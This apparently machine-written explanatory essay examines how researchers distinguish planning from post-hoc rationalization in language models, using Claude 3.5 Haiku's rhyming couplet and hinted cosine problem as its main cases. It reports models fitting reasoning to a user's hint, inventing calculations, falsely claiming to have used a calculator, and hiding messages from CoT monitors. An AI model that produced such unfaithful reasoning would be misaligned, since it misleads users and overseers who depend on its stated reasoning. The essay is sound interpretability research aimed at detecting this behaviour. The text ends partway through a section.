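# Telling planning apart from post-hoc rationalization inside a language model

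## Two texts written towards an endpoint chosen in advance

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token at a time. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a line break. At each step the model takes in all the text so far, gives every possible next token a probability, adds one token to the end, and starts again. This procedure doesn't require the model to look beyond the next token. But researchers have found cases in which a model settles early on a word or an answer, called the endpoint, and then writes the text that leads up to it.

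A poet who wants to end a line on a certain rhyme has to prepare for it, and a model that does the same is planning. A model may also take its answer from a guess or a user's remark, then write reasoning that looks like a derivation of that answer. This is post-hoc rationalization, and it can mislead readers because the reasoning is presented as the route to an answer the model reached another way. It is usually called motivated reasoning when a cue, such as a user's suggestion, supplied the answer. Planned and rationalized text can look alike, since both are fluent and both reach the chosen endpoint.

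The difference matters because people rely on models' written reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. This often improves the answer and gives users and safety researchers something to check. How useful that check is depends on the chain of thought's faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects the process that produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats reasoning as faithful when the prompt affects the answer through the written steps, and as unfaithful when some of that influence bypasses them.

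The clearest pair of examples comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025). Researchers at Anthropic studied the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's small production model, as it wrote a rhyming couplet and worked a trigonometry problem. They found that in both texts the endpoint was set before the model wrote the words leading to it. The couplet is competent verse, but the trigonometry contains a made-up number.

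### How researchers trace a computation

A language model represents each token as a long vector of numbers, which a stack of layers changes step by step. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. Each layer reads from a running sum, called the residual stream, and adds its result to it. Some layers are multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at a single token's position, and others are attention layers, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones. The residual stream at the last position then determines the probabilities for the next token.

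If a model picks the last word of a line before writing the line, the choice must be in the activations at some earlier position, because the word is not yet in the text. Attention must then carry the choice forward to wherever it takes effect. To show that the model planned, a researcher must find something in the activations that represents the later word and show that the later word depends on it.

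Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron typically responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in the companion methods paper *Circuit Tracing*, therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to do the work of the MLPs using more legible units called features. A feature is inactive on most text and active on some recognisable kind of it, such as mentions of Texas. It reads the residual stream at one layer, activates if the value it reads passes a threshold, and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. Training rewards the transcoder for matching the original outputs and for keeping most features off. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. People label features afterwards by looking at the passages that activate them, so every label is an interpretation.

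Once researchers have identified a model's features, they can draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how those features contributed to each other and to the output on one prompt. For example, Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas contribute to features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also has direct links from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses a shortcut as well as the two-step inference.

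The strength of a link has an exact definition. Let $a_s$ be the activation of a source feature $s$, and let $w_{s \to t}$ be the effect of one unit of $s$ on the input of a target feature $t$. The link between them is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

and the links into a feature add up to its whole input before the threshold applies. Whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce enters the sum as an "error node", a contribution with no explanation behind it. The addition works out only because Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed, meaning the record of which earlier positions each position drew on. An attribution graph can therefore show what information moved from one position to another. It cannot show why the model moved it, and this gap returns in the trigonometry problem.

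A full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of links. Ameisen and colleagues prune it to the most influential part, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. They then group related features by hand. The resulting graph is only a hypothesis about Haiku, because it describes the transcoder's version of the computation and the original model could work differently. Researchers test the hypothesis by interfering with the original model while it runs.

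Steering means adding a chosen vector $v$ to the activations $h$ during generation, so that the model continues from $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A positive $\alpha$ injects a feature, and a negative one suppresses it. Ablation removes part of the activations or sets it to zero, to see what depended on it. Patching replaces activations from one run with activations from another. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues turned the Texas features down and switched on California features that they had found with a prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Jacopin (2026) used patching alone in *Planning or Improvisation?*, copying the entire residual stream at a line break, layer by layer, from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme.

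A probe is a small predictor that learns to read some property off the model's activations without changing the model. For instance, *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word of the second line from the activations at the line break before it. If a probe like this succeeds, the information is present at that point, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses it.

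### The couplet

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet that opened with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model chose the most probable token at every step and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The last word has to both rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after "carrot" and "hunger".

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the research, says that the team set out to show that the model did not plan. The researchers expected Haiku to improvise, writing the line without an ending chosen in advance. Features for the rhyme and features for the subject would combine to favour "rabbit" only at the last word.

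The attribution graph for "rabbit" contradicted this. Important parts of the graph were at the line break, before the second line began. Features active on the word "it" fed into features for the rhyming sounds, which fed into features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". Links ran from the line break to the features that promote "rabbit" at the end of the line.

Interventions at the line break supported the graph. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they injected "green", a feature found in a different poem, it wrote a line ending in "green" that made sense but did not rhyme. If the sound of the first line had determined the last word at the moment Haiku wrote it, almost any word ending in "-it" should have been more likely than "green".

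Lindsey and colleagues also tried the same intervention at each token of the prompt in turn, pushing "rabbit" and "habit" down and "green" up, and measured the probability of a different final word. The intervention had an effect only at the line break. This agrees with the graph, in which the planning features are active only on that token.

The evidence so far supports forward planning, in which an early internal representation of the endpoint causes the endpoint to appear later. That evidence would also fit a model that stores the final word but doesn't use it to choose the words before it. So the researchers drew another graph, for the word "like" in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features appeared there too, feeding a group of features that are usually active just before phrases such as "like a". Comparing hunger to a rabbit calls for "like", whereas hunger can be described directly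 as a habit. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the transition changed to one that suits "habit". This is backward planning, in which the model chooses the intermediate words so that they lead to the endpoint.

The researchers then had Haiku rewrite the whole second line under each intervention, with 500 samples per experiment, and found that it restructured the line to reach the new last word. To test more poems, they injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25, and in 70% of cases the line ended in the injected word. Some of the results show well how Haiku prepares for that word. After a first line about boxes of books, the "green" injection produced "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green", while the "rabbit" injection produced stories that make pages "hop and bounce" like the animal. One of the successes they print ends with "a timid hare", which suggests that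 the feature represents something a little broader than the word "rabbit".

Poems about moonlight or bookshelves end on "rabbit" far less than 70% of the time, so the injected feature plainly governs the line. Because the researchers supplied the plan, this shows that Haiku has a mechanism for writing towards a word, and that the mechanism works on a word supplied from outside, but not how often the model forms such a plan unaided. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their transcoder may lack features for some words, or Haiku may sometimes improvise; they leave both possibilities open. Jacopin points out that they also do not state how strong the steering was in the injection experiment.

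### The cosine

The trigonometry problem was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. Haiku has no calculator and cannot compute a cosine like that directly. In the prompt, the user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4. A cue like this, which points to one answer whether or not that answer is right, is called a hint. Anthropic describes this hint as incorrect, and it is: with the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is about 3.8.

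Haiku's chain of thought gave the cosine as 0.8. Lindsey and colleagues traced this value back through the attribution graph and found that it depended on the user's suggested answer, 4, and on the multiplication by 5 still to come. (The 5 came from both the prompt and the model's own words about multiplying by it.) Together, these inputs activated features for dividing by 5, then a group that the researchers label "4 / 5 → 0.8", then features that promote the digit 8. In algebraic terms, Haiku solved $5x = 4$ for the cosine, so that multiplying by 5 would give the user's answer.

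The researchers tested this by inhibiting each group of features in turn. Inhibiting "say 8" or "4 / 5 → 0.8" made responses beginning with 8 less likely. Inhibiting "5", "divide by 5" or "4" moved the response away from 0.8. In every case the groups further along the circuit also became less active, but this is weaker support than it looks. The intervention method holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so some effects of one feature on another agree with the graph by construction. Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's output as the most important validation. The effect of inhibiting "4" is the most informative of these changes, because a genuine calculation of the cosine of 23,423 could not depend on the user's number.

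For contrast, they gave Haiku a problem it could solve, which required the square root of 0.64. The graph showed the model finding the square root of 64, which is 8, and using that to get 0.8. The written step matched this computation, so the chain of thought was faithful on this point. The same value, 0.8, also appears in the cosine problem. Someone with only the two texts would see it used the same way in both, correctly multiplied by 5 to get 4.

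Lindsey and colleagues also looked at the same cosine without a suggested answer. Haiku then wrote that it had used a calculator, which cannot be true, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. They call this "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making up an answer without regard for the truth. They are cautious about the negative finding because their method misses much of what the model does. The guess could, for example, rely on statistics. A cosine curve is flat near its top and bottom, so values close to 1 and −1 come up most often when an angle is picked at random. The density at $x$ is $1/(\pi\sqrt{1-x^2})$, and a model could have learned that tendency from its training.

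The text gives a false account of how the model arrived at its guess, but nothing in the graph suggests that the number had to fit an answer already in place. The same is true of a simple sum that the researchers examined. Haiku correctly added 36 and 59 and, when they asked how, described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Internally, one pathway had estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. An invented or inaccurate account of the working is therefore not enough to diagnose motivated reasoning, which also requires that the answer shaped the steps.

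### Changing the suggested answer

If the answer shaped the steps, a different suggested answer should produce different steps. Lindsey and colleagues tested this on the cosine and square-root prompts by varying the answer the user claimed to have found. On the cosine prompt, Haiku's chain of thought consistently ended at the new suggestion. On the square-root prompt, Haiku always computed the square root of 64 as 8 and reached the correct answer, whatever the user had claimed.

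The decisive result of the trigonometry study is that the model's cosine changed with the answer the user claimed to have got. Testing this requires no access to the model's interior, because the experimenter only changes the claimed answer in the prompt and reads the output. The claim has no bearing on the mathematics, so a calculated cosine would have stayed the same. The mechanism in the graph predicts that the cosine will change to fit the claim, to 0.6 for a claimed answer of 3 and 0.4 for a claimed answer of 2. The graph gave a specific account of how the hint entered the reasoning, and the varied hints showed that this account held for more than the one number the researchers had traced.

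The hints had some effect on the square-root problem, as Haiku did some second-guessing before it arrived at the right answer. A suggestion can thus affect a chain of thought without determining its conclusion. The test for rationalization is whether the conclusion changes, so second-guessing in response to a user's number is not enough to show it.

In the cosine problem, the hint entered the written reasoning at the step where the cosine should have been, and the rest of the text follows from that step. Checking whether the conclusion follows from the steps would therefore reveal no error, even though the stated origin of that earlier step is false.

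### What the tracing leaves out

These cases are hand-picked. Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes, biased by what their tools can detect. They offer them as evidence that a mechanism operates in a certain context, so the examples don't show how often it does. The couplet finding is supported by 25 other poems, but the cosine study rests on one problem with varying hints, and they call it somewhat artificial. They also started with a clear guess about what they would find, which someone auditing an unfamiliar output usually lacks.

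The most awkward gap for the study of rationalization is that the graph does not explain attention. It shows the user's 4 entering a division, but not why the model drew on the 4. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this gap with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, where 1945 is option B. Haiku picks B, and the graph traces this choice to the letter B in the prompt. It omits the step of most interest, which is how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

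So the mechanism behind the decision to use the hint is unknown. Lindsey and colleagues conjecture that features for sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with its user, or for using hints in general might be involved, but they could not show either. They also suggest that Haiku may resort to unfaithful reasoning when a question is too hard for it. The contrast between the cosine and the square root fits that idea but cannot settle it, because one hard problem and one easy problem differ in many ways. Later in 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues extended attribution graphs to attention in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Their method splits each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the position that receives information and one at the position that supplies it. On the 1945 question, they found "correct answer" features that drew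 attention to the right option. The cosine case lacks an analysis of this kind.

The transcoder also imitates the model imperfectly. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer research model with their largest transcoder for it, and tested the result on tokens that the original model predicted correctly but without much confidence. Its most likely next token matched the original model's half of the time. The graphs match the model better than this suggests because error nodes make up the difference on each prompt, but those nodes don't explain what the model is doing. The graphs predicted the effects of interventions reasonably well a few layers later and much worse many layers later, so short chains of cause and effect, such as a division feeding a digit, are safer to believe than long ones. The work is also slow. Anthropic estimates that a prompt of only tens of words takes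 a few hours of human effort, and the reasoning of modern models can run to thousands of words.

Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024 and is old and small by the standards of late 2026. Researchers have since tested how far the findings generalize. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a "rabbit" plan at the same line break in Claude Opus 4.6, but Jacopin could not find one in open models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. To study rationalization, Anthropic has tested newer reasoning models on questions that contain hints, and *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses attribution graphs to look for a sign of unfaithful reasoning that holds across prompts.

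### Both texts run backwards

Lindsey and colleagues discuss the couplet and the cosine under one heading, as two examples of a model working backward from a goal, and the description fits both. In the couplet, "rabbit" is active inside the model before the comparison that leads to it, just as 4 is active before 0.8 in the trigonometry problem. When a researcher interferes with either endpoint, the text leading to it changes. A test that looked only for these properties would return the same result for the rhyme and the false calculation.

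The couplet deceives nobody, though, so working backwards cannot itself be the fault. Finding an early endpoint in a model's activations therefore does not show that the model is rationalizing. Working backwards can be legitimate in mathematics too. "If your answer is 4, the cosine must be 0.8" is true, and a sensible way to start checking the user's result. Haiku did that division, but then wrote down the result as the value of the cosine.

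## What could separate planning from rationalization

In both the couplet and the cosine problem, the model works backwards from an endpoint, so rationalization might just be planning with an answer in place of a rhyme. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *What's the Plan?*, where they review earlier evidence that language models plan. Researchers had found that models nudged towards a wrong answer often write reasoning that supports it. Maar and colleagues argue that the suggested answer must be present inside the model before it writes the reasoning, which is forward planning, and that the model then fits its steps to that answer, which is backward planning. In a forum comment, one reader of Anthropic's findings likewise described faked reasoning as a special case of planning ahead.

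The idea predates the couplet study. Turpin's *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain of Thought Prompting* (2023) is a forum post about experiments with biased prompts. In the comments, a reader asked how a model could fit its reasoning to an answer it had not yet given. Turpin replied that the model may represent a guess internally before it starts to reason. Training shapes early representations to help with all later tokens, not only the next one, and Turpin was willing to bet that models do something similar when they write rhymes.

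The argument is right about the mechanism. Maar and colleagues count planning as successful when the early representation helps cause the goal words and the words in between make the goal words more likely. Writing 0.8 for the cosine makes an answer of 4 more likely, just as a comparison makes "rabbit" more likely, so both texts count as planning. But the definition leaves out whether the steps are true and how a reader will interpret them. Maar and colleagues don't need either to measure planning in poems and short answers, but someone auditing a chain of thought needs both.

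The argument's conclusion that the answer *must* be there from the start is also too strong, because a hint stays in the prompt and the model can draw on it at any token. Another commenter on the 2023 post pointed out that a bias might act only at the end, by making the correct answer improbable as the last token, in which case the model would not need an early endpoint. This fits Turpin's earlier observation that in many of the biased explanations, the reasoning was normal until a caveat or a mistake near the end tipped it towards the biased answer. Turpin took this as a sign that the planning effect was limited, at least in the models of 2023.

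Later work has found early endpoints in many cases. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) could usually predict a model's final answer from its activations at the last token before the reasoning began. A given rationalized text may still have had no early endpoint, so an auditor has to test for one.

The human concepts behind these terms also cover more than one fault. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that people often give plausible but inaccurate explanations of their decisions, without knowing what influenced them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, draw a parallel with language models but add that they do not claim models think like people. Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) deals with people who want to reach a particular conclusion. They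 look for reasons to support it, but can keep believing it only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. Haiku's false account of how it added 36 and 59 resembles the cases Nisbett and Wilson described. The cosine problem is closer to Kunda's, although nobody has shown that Haiku has anything like a person's motive for agreeing.

### Five differences

An auditor could learn more from five differences than from the presence of a plan: where the endpoint came from, whether the steps could overturn it, whether the answer depends on the steps, whether the premises are true, and what the text is presented as. This list combines several lines of research and is not an established scheme.

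*Origin* is whether the endpoint came from the task or from a cue that is no evidence for it. A cue is no evidence when it is equally likely to appear whether the answer it points to is right or wrong:

$$P(\text{cue} \mid \text{answer right}) = P(\text{cue} \mid \text{answer wrong})$$

Researchers can test whether a cue produced a model's answer by removing the cue, or pointing it at something else, and seeing whether the answer changes. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, ask a model each multiple-choice question once without a hint and then once with a hint towards each option. They call an answer motivated if the model switches to the hinted option, resistant if it keeps to a different option despite the hint, and aligned if it would have chosen the hinted option anyway. Motivated and aligned answers can look identical because the model gives the hinted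 option in both cases, but they differ in what it would have answered without the hint.

Mirtaheri and Belkin hint at every option in turn, so across the whole experiment their hints carry no information about the right answer. The model has no access to that fact, and a hint such as "An expert indicates the answer is A" would be a good reason to lean towards A outside an experiment. The test can therefore show that an answer came from a cue, but deciding whether the model should have ignored the cue requires a judgement about the situation. The test also needs a cue that can be removed from the prompt. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found unfaithful reasoning on realistic prompts with no planted bias, in 16.3% of question pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.0% for ChatGPT-4o. If an implicit bias in the model produced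 those answers, the prompt contains no cue to remove.

*Revisability* is whether the steps could have led the model to a different endpoint. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, define post-hoc reasoning as reasoning produced after a certain conclusion has already been guaranteed. "Guaranteed" is much stronger than "predictable". A model might favour one answer strongly enough at the start for a probe to detect it, and still abandon it when a calculation gives a different result.

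The test is therefore whether the model changes its answer when sound working conflicts with the early endpoint. Haiku passes on the square-root problem, since it reached the correct answer whatever the user had claimed. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found less resistance in reasoning models deciding whether to call a tool (an outside program). When they used steering to reverse a model's early decision, the chain of thought often rationalized the reversal.

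Two texts can differ in *mediation*, which is whether the answer depends on the written steps. An experimenter can test this by cutting, altering or replacing the steps and seeing whether the answer changes. In Barez and colleagues' strict version of the test, a statement in the reasoning is irrelevant and should not be there if replacing it with its opposite doesn't change the answer.

Mediation, where the answer depends on the written working, is easy to confuse with revisability, where the working could overturn the answer. Suppose someone edits Haiku's working to give the cosine as 0.6, and Haiku then answers 3. Its answer would depend on the written cosine. Without the edit, though, Haiku writes whichever cosine produces the user's number, so its working was never going to overturn that number, even if the answer depends entirely on that working.

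*Truth* is whether the model changes its premises to fit the endpoint. We can test this by comparing two outputs with different endpoints, fact by fact, and looking for premises that changed although nothing relevant to them did. Checking the steps against the facts will find false ones but won't explain them, since Haiku made up a cosine even when no user had suggested an answer. The comparison can miss cases where a model reaches a chosen conclusion from true premises by leaving out the ones that count against it.

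*Claim* is whether the model presents the text as how it reached the answer. Most chains of thought do this, if only by placing the steps before the answer and joining them with "so" and "therefore", but poems don't. Mirtaheri and Belkin describe models rationalizing a hinted choice as if they would have given the same answer without the hint. Removing the hint shows whether that claim is true.

Whether reasoning is post hoc depends on the setting as well as the words. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes training a model to reason post hoc. The training prompts gave the correct answer and asked for plausible reasoning to support it. The target responses were the same chains of thought used to train an ordinary model for comparison. The same text is therefore a derivation in one data set and post-hoc reasoning in the other. The paper calls the reasoning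 in the second case "inevitably post-hoc" because the answer came first. By that standard, a teacher who explains a solution from the answer key is also reasoning post hoc.

### The paths from a hint to an answer

Several of these differences are easier to see in a causal graph, where an arrow means that one thing affects another.

```
question Q ──┐                       ┌──> written steps C ──┐
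             ├──> early endpoint E ──┤                      ├──> answer A
hint H ──────┘                       └──────────────────────┘
```

The model can attend to the prompt at every token, so the question and the hint also affect the steps and the answer directly, through arrows that the drawing omits. Planning, as Maar and colleagues use the term, follows the path from E through C to A. A bias that acts only on the last token follows the omitted arrow from H to A.

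Origin concerns the arrows into E, and mediation concerns the arrow from C to A. Revisability depends on whether the question can still change the steps and the answer once E is in place. Truth and claim don't correspond to any arrow. Truth depends on whether the steps match the world, and claim depends on whether what the text implies about the graph matches the graph itself, so someone has to read the text to judge either.

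Causal mediation analysis, a method that Judea Pearl set out in 2001, measures how much of the hint's influence takes each path. Let $Y(h, c)$ be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer when its written steps are $c$, with $h = 1$ if the prompt contains the hint and $h = 0$ if it doesn't. Let $C_1$ be the steps the model writes with the hint and $C_0$ the steps it writes without it. Averaged over many samples, the effects are

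$$\text{total} = Y(1, C_1) - Y(0, C_0)$$

$$\text{direct} = Y(1, C_0) - Y(0, C_0)$$

$$\text{indirect} = Y(1, C_1) - Y(1, C_0)$$

The total effect is how much adding the hint raises the chance of the hinted answer when the model writes its own steps both with and without the hint. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter adds the hint but makes the model continue from the steps it wrote without the hint, so any change can't have come through the written steps. The indirect effect is the further change when the experimenter keeps the hint in the prompt and replaces those steps with the ones the model wrote after seeing the hint. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total.

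Suppose a model picks option B 10% of the time without a hint and 70% of the time with one. If it picks B 25% of the time when it is given the hint but has to continue from the reasoning it wrote without the hint, the hint's direct effect is 15 percentage points. Its indirect effect, through the written reasoning, is the other 45 points, or three quarters of the total.

Researchers can also measure the indirect effect without the hint in the prompt, as $Y(0, C_1) - Y(0, C_0)$. The two versions differ when the hint and the steps interact, for example if the steps leave two options open and the model uses the hint to choose between them. Studies that report an indirect effect are therefore comparable only if they use the same version. Both versions make the model continue from text it wrote under a different prompt, which can itself affect the result.

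Neither effect isolates the influence of the early endpoint, E. A hint may shape the steps through E, or the model may attend to the hint again while writing them, and the indirect effect includes both paths. Separating them requires intervening on the activations that represent E, for example by steering or patching, while keeping the prompt fixed.

### When a model ignores its own reasoning

*The Case for CoT Unfaithfulness Is Overstated* (nostalgebraist, 2024) uses a thought experiment to argue that a model isn't necessarily dishonest or faulty when its answer doesn't follow from its written steps. An experimenter asks you which language people speak most in Paris, then takes control of your voice. You hear yourself explain that Paris is in France and that everyone in France speaks Italian. You get your voice back just in time for the final word, and can say either "Italian", which is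 consistent with what you just said, or "French", which is true.

Most honest people who know the answer to a question would give it even after being shown faulty reasoning that leads to a different one. When a model does the same in a test that corrupts its chain of thought, the test counts the answer as unfaithful because it doesn't follow from the written steps. Lanham and colleagues used tests of this kind and found that larger models relied less on their written reasoning. They suggested that this is because larger models find more questions easy, which would make the result less worrying. They could also predict the results of their other tests well from how often a model's answer changed when it had no chain of thought at all.

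For easy questions, nostalgebraist suggests that the model's actual reasoning may produce both the written steps and the answer, with neither causing the other. The steps could then describe that reasoning accurately even though the answer doesn't depend on them. A model could also hide a message in innocent-looking steps and base its answer on that message, so that the answer depends on text that misrepresents the reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) summarizes Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg's 2020 definition of faithfulness as the alignment between an explanation and the model's true reasoning process. By that definition, mediation, in which the answer depends on the written steps, is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness.

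Barez and colleagues consider faithfulness from the perspective of someone who has to rely on the explanation. They call a chain of thought faithful only if its steps are sound, the conclusion causally depends on those steps, and the steps disclose all the relevant causes. In their example, a self-driving car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies them as a static sign, while the written reasoning reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who trusted that reasoning would debug the wrong fault. Barez and colleagues also estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought treat it as a way to interpret a model, so this misplaced trust is common among researchers.

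Barez and colleagues give an example in which a model wrongly calculates the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without mentioning the change. To them, this silent correction shows that the answer came from a computation the reader can't see. By the reasoning of nostalgebraist's Paris example, the model sensibly put truth before consistency. Both descriptions are correct, because the first is about whether the text records how the model reached its answer, while the second is about the answer itself.

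The Paris argument is weaker here than it looks, because the model produced the 16 itself, whereas in the Paris example the experimenter supplied the false statement, a setup nostalgebraist stresses is artificial. The model could have written "that should be 13", and readers lose information because it didn't. The argument is a good reason to distrust tests that plant errors, but it doesn't justify leaving a model's own errors unacknowledged.

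Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain of thought that fails to mention a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because a model's computation is spread over many components at once and any account of it in ordinary sentences has to leave things out. To test this, they sampled the same prompts repeatedly, reasoning that if the omission is only compression, some other sample should mention the hint. When the hint was attributed to a Stanford professor, one small model, Gemma 3 4B, mentioned it in at least one of 16 samples close to 90% of the time. When the hint was hidden in formatting or metadata, extra samples made little difference. The first result shows that the model can report the professor's influence, but it does little to help someone who has only one sample and finds no mention of the professor in it.

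How complete a chain of thought needs to be depends on the auditor's purpose. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examines whether the chain of thought contains enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice. Its experiments suggest that it might. A monitor looking for signs of a dangerous plan can tolerate many omissions that would invalidate a diagnosis of where one answer came from.

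A correction to the 2024 essay matters for that diagnosis. nostalgebraist had described Turpin's experiments as cases where the written steps stay roughly constant while the answer changes, which would be a direct effect. A commenter pointed out that the steps do change. When the user suggested that "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was not a plausible sentence, the model wrote that shooting from outside the eighteen was not a common phrase in soccer. The phrase is common, and the model never mentioned the user's suggestion. nostalgebraist accepted the point and marked the original account as confused.

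In the graph, this moves the bias from the direct arrow to the path through the steps. The answer in the football example follows from what the model wrote, so an experimenter might well find a large indirect effect even though the text is a rationalization. Zaman and Srivastava found that unmentioned hints can act through the chain of thought, and they offer this as a reply to the charge that such reasoning is merely post-hoc. Their finding shows that the text can contribute to the answer. But a false premise about football can contribute to an answer just as a true one can, so mediation does not rule out that the reasoning was built to fit the answer.

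The cosine problem may be another such case, though Barez and colleagues write that the hint drove the final answer and that the steps had little causal impact on it. Lindsey and colleagues tested what shaped the written 0.8, but their test doesn't show how much the final 4 then depended on it.

### Six cases

The table applies the five differences to a typical version of each of six cases. The entries are judgements, not measurements. In the proof case, a mathematician wants to show that $x + 1/x \ge 2$ for every positive $x$. The mathematician starts from that inequality, works back to $(x-1)^2 \ge 0$, which is always true, and then writes the argument forward, checking each line.

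| Case | Did the endpoint come from the task? | Could the steps overturn it? | Does the answer depend on the steps? | Are the premises true? | Is the text presented as the route? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rhyme chosen in advance | Yes | Rarely | Partly, as the line leads up to the word | Not at issue | No |
| A teacher explaining a known answer | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| A proof found backwards and checked forwards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as what establishes the result |
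| An expert's hint, disclosed | No, from a cue that may be evidence | Perhaps | Partly | Yes | Only in part, as the text credits the expert |
| A hint, undisclosed | No, from a cue | No | Often | Not always | Yes |
| A recalled sum with invented working | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Two of these cases, the undisclosed hint and the recalled sum, are post-hoc rationalization. In both, the model presents its steps as the route to an answer that it reached another way. No column picks out exactly those two for the right reason. Origin misses the recalled sum and flags the disclosed hint as much as the undisclosed one. Revisability wrongly flags the teacher, who would not change the answer because an explanation went badly. Mediation also wrongly flags the teacher, and it may miss the undisclosed hint.

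The truth column is no better at separating the cases. Every line of the invented working for the sum is correct arithmetic, and only the suggestion that the model added that way is false. The claim column comes closest, but it also picks out the proof and every honest derivation. Claiming to be the route to the answer is a fault only if the claim is false, and establishing that takes evidence from one of the other columns. For the proof, the forward check does establish the result. For the recalled sum, a test of mediation would show that the answer stays the same without the working.

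The two rationalizations also differ in how much harm they do. Someone who only wants the sum of 36 and 59 can follow the invented working and confirm that it is 95. The same text would mislead a researcher studying how the model adds. Cox and colleagues similarly suggest that post-hoc reasoning may be useful when the model's early belief is correct but can lead to undesirable behaviour when it is false.

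A hint's undisclosed influence is hardest to detect when every premise in the model's stated reasoning is true. Suppose a user mentions preferring one of two job candidates, and the model lists that candidate's real strengths and the other's real weaknesses before recommending the user's favourite. Each statement is true, and the recommendation follows from them. To find out whether the preference determined the recommendation, someone would have to rerun the prompt with the preference removed or reversed and see whether the recommendation and the chosen facts change.

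## Testing whether the model has a plan

To show that a model planned an endpoint, a researcher has to find the endpoint in the activations before it appears in the text, change it there, and check that the words in between change to suit the new one. Finding it is the easiest of these steps. Researchers who have also changed it disagree about which models plan, partly because they define "plan" differently.

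### Decoding the endpoint early

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, tested how much they could predict about a response before the model had written any of it. They used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and their base versions, which had not been trained to follow instructions. For each prompt, they saved the activations from which the model would produce its first token, then let it write the full response. They trained probes to predict six properties of the finished text from those activations: its length, the number of steps in a mathematical solution, the animal in a story, the option chosen after an explanation, whether an answer would be correct, and whether the model would judge a claim correctly.

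The probes did better than chance. For one chat model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the rank correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.85 for response length and 0.82 for the number of reasoning steps, where 1 would mean that the probe put every response in the right order. On prompts from a different data set, the correlations fell to 0.64 and 0.66. When Dong and colleagues asked the models themselves to estimate properties of their responses in advance, all of them did much worse than the probes, and the chat models did only slightly better than the base models.

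The probes' accuracy started high, dropped as the response went on, and rose again towards the end. Dong and colleagues suggest that a model begins with an outline, then works on local details, and has a clearer target once more of the text is written. But the probes were trained on the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, so the dip could also mean that the model stores the same information in another form while writing.

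A probe can also succeed without detecting a plan. If some prompts are in French and others in English, a probe can tell "oui" or "non" from "yes" or "no" just by detecting the language. Dong and colleagues guarded against shortcuts like this by making the models explain before they answered, so that the first token would not reveal the answer. A probe could still use shortcuts in the prompt, such as predicting a long response because the prompt requests an essay, or more steps because the problem is hard.

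A better control is a second predictor that is given only the prompt's text. *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026) applies this control to text-only models that write code for pictures. Before a model wrote any code, a probe predicted which parts of the canvas the model would fill. The target was the model's average layout over many responses to the same prompt, because a single response shows only one of the layouts the model might have drawn. The probe outperformed the text-only predictor in all eight models, explaining on average about 16 percentage points more of the variation.

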